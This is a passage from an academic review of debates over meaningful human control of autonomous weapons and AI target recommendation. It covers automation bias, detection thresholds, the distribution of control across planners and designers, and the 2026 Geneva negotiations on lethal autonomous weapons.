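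Hälterlein and Weber examined a screenshot of an aerial view in which the software has labelled two vehicles as targets, with probabilities of 83 and 79 per cent. The software identifies the first as a Russian SA-22, a mobile air defence system. In an enlarged picture, red squares mark a "cannon" and a "radar", and green ticks appear beside the rules of engagement and signals intelligence. The operator can click buttons such as "Review" and "Investigate" to learn more.

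Koch (2022), in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*, starts from the premise that democracies must be able to defend themselves "at machine speed" if necessary. Automation would take over routine and mass tasks so that people could concentrate on understanding the situation and acting responsibly. Koch does not want soldiers to confirm a recommendation simply because they trust the system. The demonstrator therefore offers "reflective assistance", which lets the operator enlarge the image, see which features the software recognised, find out which sensor "tipped the scales", and check the rules of engagement. Officers would do the task with and without AI, under stress as realistic as possible.

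Koch also disagrees with Suchman about what can be translated into code. He accepts that engineers cannot turn proportionality into an algorithm, but he thinks they might be able to do so for distinction by setting a threshold, so that the system could attack automatically only if it calculated a high enough probability that the target was a combatant. He notes that military reporting already attaches numbers to words, with "probable" meaning more than 90 per cent. He concedes that such a threshold might imply that attacking two civilians in every 100 attacks is acceptable. It would also set only the required probability, leaving open Suchman's question of what makes someone a combatant.

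Hälterlein and Weber's main objection is that the checks and the speed work against each other. Operators lose much of the time that automation was supposed to save if they investigate most of the objects on the screen, but otherwise they have to trust the system, which Koch wanted to avoid. The working group considers heavy automation unavoidable because it expects faster opponents. It therefore already plans to use the time saved by software that finds a vehicle in seconds to keep up with those opponents, rather than to look at the vehicle properly.

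They also doubt that the checks give operators real understanding. Marking a radar and a cannon does not explain how the software recognised them, or why they belong to an SA-22 and not to another vehicle, and even experts cannot follow a neural network in detail. This standard seems too demanding. An operator who can see the gun in the enlarged picture has some independent evidence, whatever happened inside the network. A green tick is much weaker evidence, because it shows only the software's conclusion and gives the operator nothing to inspect. The test scene is also easy. On a busy street with military and civilian vehicles, the software would probably have to choose which objects to show at all.

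That choice requires a threshold. With a cut-off of 80 per cent, the screen shows the vehicle rated at 83 and hides the one rated at 79. With a cut-off of 75, it shows both. If the second vehicle is an ordinary lorry, the higher cut-off prevents a false alarm. If it is another air defence system, the operator doesn't know that it is there, and aircraft may fly towards it. A lower cut-off therefore produces more false alarms but fewer missed targets. Hälterlein and Weber call the choice arbitrary, which is a little unfair, since there can be reasons to prefer one kind of mistake to the other. But whoever sets the number makes part of the targeting decision before the operator sees the screen. The American Maven Smart System, which is already in service, also assigns confidence scores to possible detections, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

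The threshold matters more because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated aid reports without looking for contrary evidence. In an error of commission, which a low threshold makes more likely, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, for example by attacking the lorry. In an error of omission, which a high threshold makes more likely, the operator overlooks something because the system didn't flag it, such as the hidden air defence vehicle. Hälterlein and Weber cite research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that training and instructions to double-check cannot prevent the bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A precise-looking figure such as 83 per cent may make the bias worse. Hälterlein and Weber cite the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which they misdate to 2004, as an example of its fatal consequences.

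A more recent case shows how hard it is to separate human error from machine error. In 2026 an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike*, internal US investigations reportedly blamed outdated data and human error, and found that the technology was not at fault. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI could have contributed even if it didn't create the faulty intelligence, because it fed that intelligence into decisions very quickly and left fewer chances to verify it. If so, asking whether the person or the software made the mistake is the wrong way to investigate the strike, as Suchman and Weber's account would predict.

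Hälterlein and Weber conclude that meaningful human control is impossible unless armed forces give up the speed they want from automation. Even then, they write, real control over such systems "does not seem feasible", and it would be inappropriate to hold operators fully responsible for fatal errors. The first claim follows fairly well from the conflict between checking and speed. The second is much stronger. Automation bias makes people worse at catching errors, but they still catch some, and the size of the effect depends on the design and the workload. Koch's planned comparison of operators with and without AI would be better evidence of this than a screenshot, if it included the pressure of a real campaign. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that a model that does well on a fixed test may behave very differently when people have to process thousands of its outputs.

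The stronger claim also applies beyond autonomous weapons. A person approves each target in the demonstrator, so official definitions would not count it as autonomous. If control is not feasible there, a treaty that only requires human approval would protect very little.

### Control over going to war

Unlike Weber, Suchman does not doubt that control is feasible. In *Il/legal War*, she calls meaningful human control "vital to the project of limiting warfighting's further automation", but she finds the concept too narrow. Because it concerns how soldiers use weapons within a war, it takes for granted both the war itself and the idea that commanders can control war rationally. She thinks this idea helps keep the arms race going, because each side automates in response to an acceleration that automation produces.

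She therefore extends the concept to military institutions and the people "in whose names warfighting is conducted". Citizens would need ways to hold war criminals to account and to prevent illegal wars. During a war, control might include refusing to use a weapon at all because the war was illegal. This follows naturally from the relational account, since it is hard to justify including the commander in the unit of analysis but not the government that gave the order.

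Her example is Katharine Gun, a translator at the British intelligence agency GCHQ. In early 2003 the United States wanted a UN Security Council resolution in support of invading Iraq. A senior figure at the US National Security Agency asked GCHQ to help monitor UN delegates' private communications for anything that might give the Americans an "edge". Gun leaked the memo, hoping to stop Britain from joining the war, and the *Observer* published the story on 2 March. She confessed to save her colleagues from interrogation, and the police arrested her. When an officer told her that she worked for the British government, she replied that she worked for the British people. Prosecutors charged her under the Official Secrets Act but dropped the case in 2004, after her lawyer threatened to use the trial to challenge the war's legality. No court ruled on her planned defence of necessity, that she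 had acted to prevent an imminent loss of life.

The case shows how many human decisions come before anyone selects a target, but "meaningful human control" is a doubtful name for power over those decisions. International law deliberately separates whether a war is lawful from how the parties fight it, so that civilians keep their protection whichever side is in the wrong. A country can go to war lawfully and with the full support of its citizens, and still use a weapon that nobody controls. Suchman wants both kinds of control, but diplomats who have not agreed on control over a single attack are unlikely to make progress by adding the causes of war to the agenda.

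Gun's case is also an example of failed control. She exposed the plan and demonstrators around the world opposed the invasion, but it went ahead. Suchman concludes that democratic control requires strengthening international institutions and dismantling structures that profit from war. The case supports her view that citizens had too little power over the decision, but it reveals little about how they could get more.

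## Other accounts of control shared between people and machines

Other writers share Suchman and Weber's view that control over a weapon is spread across many people, machines and moments, but they disagree with one another about whether autonomous weapons are acceptable. Some conclude that nobody needs to watch a weapon after launch, while others think that even a person who approves every target may control very little.

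### Control by planners and designers

The case for unsupervised weapons starts with how air forces already bomb. Umbrello (2021), in *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, uses Merel Ekelhof's account of an air strike on a military compound at night in heavy rain. Before take-off, specialists give the pilot the compound's description and coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians, the aim points and a choice of weapon, in this case GPS-guided bombs. The pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the compound, and relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier vetting to identify it. The onboard computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot agrees, and the bombs steer themselves to a target the pilot may not be able to see in such weather.

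Umbrello concludes that the debate has wrongly concentrated on the pilot, who has too little awareness of the situation for meaningful control. On this view, that control belongs to the military organisation that chose and vetted the target and planned the attack, so replacing the pilot with a machine "appears benign".

A badly designed machine may depart from the plan, so Umbrello adds a second level of control, in design, with two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A weapon's designer can meet the tracing condition even if a commander with a kill switch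 fails it because they don't understand why the weapon acts as it does.

Umbrello considers even "full" autonomy unproblematic if planners give designers the right rules and aims, and designers build a weapon that follows them. He thinks such autonomy might increase human control. He does not advocate building such weapons, and he admits that his argument works less well on the ground, where a weapon faces changing situations at close range. He would rather restrict particular types of weapon than ban autonomy as such.

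The bombing example does not fully support his conclusion. People chose the compound, so a machine sent to bomb it would be at most semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but the dispute is over autonomous weapons.

Umbrello does not cite Suchman. He bases his account of shared control on systems theory, the study of wholes whose parts affect one another, and on its engineering branch, which draws on cybernetics. Suchman and Weber also begin their history of machine autonomy with cybernetics, but that history leads them to the opposite view of autonomous weapons.

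Other writers extend human control to a weapon's whole life cycle. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes models that cover research, testing, use, later evaluation, and reuse or retirement. These models include people whom a focus on the operator leaves out, such as those who prepare the data. But they do not settle whether early control adds to judgment during an attack or replaces it. Roff and Moyes wanted control before, during and after attacks, whereas on Umbrello's argument, good planning and design can make up for the absence of an operator.

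### Limits set before launch

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that autonomous weapons would fail their tracking condition, because such weapons could neither follow the reasoning that international law requires nor adjust to the morally important features of their surroundings. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, replies that the condition is wrong. He imagines setting his office thermostat on a day when a colleague who falls ill in the cold is due to visit. The thermostat cannot adjust for the colleague, but Wood still controls it, and if the room is too cold, he is at fault for forgetting. In his view, machines never decide anything; they carry out processes that people set in motion.

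Wood cares most about how tightly people limit those processes beforehand. His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can distinguish a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A competent user keeps it away from building sites and sends it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The user can also make it switch itself off after an hour, require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, and load a list of markings that identify things it must not strike. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon follows them. He thinks people have to be in the policy loop but don't have to be in the firing loop.

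He calls the demand for control over each attack a "ban in disguise". It would rule out anti-missile systems already in service, and perhaps ordinary munitions that split into several warheads with separate targets.

Wood then distinguishes two ways of using a machine. A will-extending system helps a person carry out a decision they have already made. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and sends a weapon that can do it, each strike carries out the soldier's will. A will-offloading system makes the decision for the person. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. Its users start to think only after they have seen its recommendation, and automation bias inclines them to accept it. A user who simply defers to the software has no control over the strikes, even if they approve every one.

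This almost reverses Sharkey's scale, on which a person who chooses among a program's suggestions has more control than one who launches a weapon and leaves it unsupervised. Weber doubted that operators of the Ethical AI Demonstrator would have real control, so she could agree with Wood about the software, but they disagree about the unsupervised weapon.

The distinction depends more on how people use a machine than on the machine itself. Wood concedes that good design and training can keep the use of recommendation software from becoming will-offloading. By the same reasoning, a planner who accepts an anti-tank weapon's default settings, or gets the grid square from a target-recommending program, has offloaded the decision before launch. The relational account would predict this. But Wood, who cites Umbrello but not Suchman, holds that only people have agency.

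Wood's standard of control is also low. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun, though he is using it criminally. This is hard to reconcile with Wood's later requirement that users be able to foresee roughly what a weapon will do. Under so low a standard, showing that a weapon is under control does little to show that anyone should use it. Wood accepts this, and says that other moral and legal principles may still forbid some autonomous weapons. He also assumes that users act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

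### What can change after launch

In the works considered here, Suchman and Weber do not discuss Umbrello or Wood, and neither man discusses them, so the following exchange is a reconstruction. Suchman and Weber could accept nearly everything that Umbrello and Wood write about the number of people behind a strike. Following Suchman's argument about rules, they would object that planners can judge only the situation they expect. After launch, a tank crew may climb out with their hands up, or a farmer may start work at night because rain is coming. The weapon stays within its limits, but nobody can revise them. Suchman and Weber might see the pilot in the rain as a reason to worry about present-day bombing, not as a standard for future weapons.

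Wood answers critics of this kind much as Horowitz and Scharre did with the catapult, by pointing out that anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and fire-and-forget missiles also attack after the last human decision. Soldiers control the actions they start, but never all the consequences. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building, for example, cannot be sure that no civilian is inside.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands supervision up to the moment of impact, since that demand would rule out most artillery. The answer is weaker the longer a weapon searches. A shell lands soon after firing, near where the gunners aimed it, but a weapon that searches for an hour may find people nobody knew were there at launch. Wood himself says that precautions must increase with the distance in time and space.

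The disagreement is therefore partly about how much can change between the last human judgment and the attack. Little is likely to change during a ten-minute search for tanks in an empty desert, although Suchman's proposed prohibition would cover it because tanks have crews. But when a weapon searches for individual fighters in a town, it is hard to think of a limit on time, place or sensors that would keep civilians out of its way, so Wood's own method gives little support to using the weapon there.

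### How machines change their users

Umbrello and Wood both rely on planners and users being able to judge clearly what a machine will do. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), doubts that people keep this ability when they work inside such systems. She rejects the idea that technology is a neutral tool and describes an AI weapon as a "cognitive assemblage", Katherine Hayles's term for people and machines whose decisions affect one another. She mostly discusses systems in which a person still takes part in the attack.

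Schwarz bases moral agency on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it is their own and responds to reasons. Wood uses the same theory in his thermostat example, where a process counts as a person's own if they set it up competently. Schwarz also asks whether the person knows enough to foresee the outcome and is free of undue influence, and she thinks AI weapons undermine both conditions.

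One difficulty is that quick, habitual thinking tends to prevail over deliberation when people work with computers. People also attribute intentions to opaque machines, a point for which Schwarz draws on Suchman's 2007 book rather than her chapter with Weber. People can't observe one another's intentions directly, so they infer them from behavior, and they do the same with machines. The machine then comes to seem like an expert and its user like a novice.

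Operators also know less about a system than they would about a human colleague. Schwarz describes a neural network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by whether there was snow in the picture. An operator who suspects a commander of prejudice may know enough about the commander's past to challenge an order, but usually cannot examine a network's reasons in a similar way. Experience with one system might help, but frequent software updates keep changing it. Schwarz shares Suchman's worry about speed, and adds that predicting what is about to happen itself creates pressure to act.

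Schwarz concludes that people probably cannot keep morally meaningful control over such weapons, and fears that soldiers will lose the skill of making moral decisions about killing. She still values the legal demand for human control as a restraint on automation. Her evidence is strongest for operators who must respond to a machine in seconds. Planners with days to prepare are under less pressure, which supports Wood's argument, but they too can misjudge a network that has learned to recognise snow instead of the intended object.

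Bode, a professor of international relations in Denmark, comes closest to Suchman and Weber's theory. Like them, she draws on Barad and holds that agency arises in the relations between people and machines. She prefers to study human agency, the capacity to make choices and act, rather than control, because "control" suggests a person directing a machine from outside. She does not cite Suchman and Weber's chapter, although she cites Sharkey's in the same volume and a later article that Suchman co-wrote.

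Bode mainly criticizes the military idea of human–machine teaming. British doctrine, for example, assigns tasks according to what people and machines are each best at, as if those strengths were fixed. But handing a task to a machine changes what remains for the person. Someone who now only watches has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, which people do badly. If something goes wrong, that person may take the blame for a decision they had little real part in. Bode calls this position the "moral crumple zone", a term she borrows from Madeleine Elish.

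Bode proposes that armed forces place each of their practices on a spectrum from more human to more machine agency, decide which are acceptable, and write guidelines accordingly. Giving machines more agency may matter less in sorting data than in nominating targets. Bode does not call for a ban in the policy brief, so even a writer who shares the relational premise can propose case-by-case regulation instead.

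The spectrum is a sensible planning tool, but it fits the theory badly. If agency belongs to neither the human nor the machine, it is unclear what an army would be measuring when it found more agency in the machine. Bode treats the contrast between human and machine decisions as an idealised starting point. Armies would still need something observable to measure, such as how often operators reject a recommendation and how long they take to decide.

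### The rules under negotiation in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, whose legal force remains undecided. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, calls the outcome a postponement because Russia blocked formal negotiations and the talks ended without a mandate for a treaty.

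In 2023 states asked the group of experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted these elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, and 128 countries agreed to them, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

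EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and attack a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), still required the combination to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it.

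The group's chair said that the new wording means the same as the old. A post on EJIL: Talk! questions this, because in a network one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it, and any of several weapons may attack. The devices that make up the autonomous weapon could then change from one attack to the next, and could not always be listed beforehand. Sensors that are not weapons might need a legal review merely because they could contribute to an attack.

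This definition is somewhat closer to Suchman and Weber's view, since it places autonomy in an arrangement rather than in a single device. But the arrangement consists only of technology, and the person appears only as someone who does not intervene, as in the 2012 and 2013 definitions.

The drafts replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood thinks this was because some states found the older term too political. A May 2025 draft he quotes required a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use", and required people to operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command. These requirements spread control across the process of use, from the people who make a weapon predictable to the commanders who answer for it.

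Umbrello and Wood could accept those clauses with few changes, since planners can meet them before launch. Suchman would need "context-appropriate" to mean that someone deliberates about whether the people under attack are lawful targets. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) records that delegates were still arguing about the phrase in September 2025. Unless the experts specify when the judgment must take place, a government could satisfy those clauses with a weapon that nobody monitors.
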